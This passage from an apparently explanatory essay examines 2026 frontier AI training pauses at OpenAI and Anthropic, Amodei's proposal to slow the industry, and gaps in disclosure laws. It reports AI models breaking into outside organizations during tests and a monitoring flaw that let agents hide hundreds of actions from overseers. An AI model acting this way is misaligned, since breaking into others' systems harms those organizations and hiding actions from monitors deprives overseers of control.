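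Federal officials had also recently shown that they could delay a frontier model without a new AI law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Both cases, among the clearest of their kind in 2026, occurred while the government's formal scheme for reviewing models was voluntary.

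That experience may have influenced OpenAI in August, when it announced that it was delaying Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This suggests that officials did not order the delay, but OpenAI could still have acted because it expected them to demand one. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

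The September pause covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents search for weaknesses in its defenses, fixed the ones they found and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

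Fear of voters is a poor explanation for the length of this pause. OpenAI resumed training a month before the midterms, and by Election Day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. A company trying mainly to calm voters would have had reason to wait until after the election. OpenAI may have delayed announcing the restart to avoid criticism, or because it was still finishing its account of the repairs.

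On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Giving up a planned product was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause. The reported test failures are the most direct explanation, but the FTC and a Senate committee were also already investigating the company, and customers could have sued if the model had damaged their systems. OpenAI also had a new model on sale, which made it easier to withhold the next one.

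Anthropic's pauses also followed security failures. The company disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests. On August 31 it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It was preparing to sell shares, and another incident could have hurt the price. Axios reports that in February Anthropic had weakened an earlier pledge to pause training if a model's abilities outran its controls, so the pauses were more cautious than its revised policy might have suggested.

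The order of events mostly supports the companies' own explanations, but commercial and legal interests also gave them reason to make the same decisions. Public anger may have contributed indirectly by making another incident more likely to lead to lawsuits or strict rules. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and the company decided when to end each one.

### Amodei's proposal to slow the industry

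On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for a much longer and broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried that AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and that a stronger model could do far more damage than the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that within six to 12 months such a model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

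Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises, but their presence does not slow training.

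In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that some critics saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had already filed a confidential draft of its listing documents. Alberto also says that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. An agreed slowdown could therefore make it harder for competitors to catch up, especially since Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

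Outside pressure was growing too. On September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws had called on developers to coordinate their pace, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month had also brought wide attention to safety concerns. But Amodei had signed the July petition before either event, so they can't have created his interest in a slowdown. Slower progress also isn't an obvious selling point for a company that needs fast growth to pay its enormous computing bills. His concern is probably sincere, although the proposal could still benefit him.

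His plan needs government help because a company that slows down alone may lose business to those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 8 | 2 |
| It races | 10 | 5 |

Racing is better for the developer whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival slows down, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival races. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 5, though both would have got 8 by slowing down. A penalty of 4 for racing would reduce the payoffs from racing to 6 and 1, which makes slowing down the better choice in both cases. The penalty works only if someone can detect racing and punish it.

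The business risk of a pause also depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026, which suggests that a leading company can tolerate a delay of a few weeks. Pausing for the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted would be far more dangerous for its business. Competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

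Before the 2026 incidents, *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed something similar, a scheme in which dangerous results in safety tests would trigger a pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, a developer that expects a test to stop its work may prefer a weaker test.

Trump rejected a slowdown, and China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. In November Amodei turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among his proposed principles a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. Voters have good reason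 to doubt voluntary restraint if a developer's own chief executive thinks it is not enough.

### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what the public knows about these pauses comes from the companies. Nolan reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an "internal-only research prototype" that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI disclosed its role only after the break-in. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, so even OpenAI did not know everything that was happening on its computers.

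A developer can benefit from a powerful model without selling it. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. An unreleased model could write code for its successor and help run experiments while customers have only older ones. A developer that wanted to avoid public attention could therefore keep more of its models for internal use.

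Current disclosure laws reveal only part of what companies decide internally. According to Lawfare, the main requirements of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, a group that includes the leading developers. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it starts using one internally. The developer must send California officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but these summaries are not public.

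SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to tell the public how much computing power they are using for their next model or how much of their research is done by AI.

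Outside reviewers can discover more when they have access inside a company. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times. A disclosure law would not have revealed the flaw if OpenAI had not known about it. But unless reviewers have a legal right of access, a developer can choose whom to admit and what to show them.

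The public also has little say in how models behave. Abiri describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. About half of their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tests. Anthropic's longer constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does not mention the experiment, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic used any of what it learned.

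### How far the companies' freedom extends

Abiri argues that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, and OpenAI announced personalized ads in January 2026. Companies' decisions to train a model, use it internally and end a pause are the best evidence that they control AI development, because outsiders often learn about these decisions too late to object.

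The main reply is that even secret decisions depend on resources the companies cannot hide or fully supply themselves. The companies need data centers that towns can refuse, investors who can sell, and skilled workers who can leave. A developer that loses enough of these will have to train fewer or smaller models, even if its executives want otherwise.

This argument is good for the next several years but weaker for the next training run. If a town refuses a new data center, existing data centers still keep their chips. Anthropic's share sale more than covered its computing bills for the next twelve months, so investors who lose patience may be unable to force it to change course for some time.

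Employees can act much faster, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. But few have used this power to demand that their own company stop training, and many own shares, which gives them a reason not to. They may also lose power if AI systems take over more of the research, because a company will then need fewer of the people who could have stopped it by walking out.
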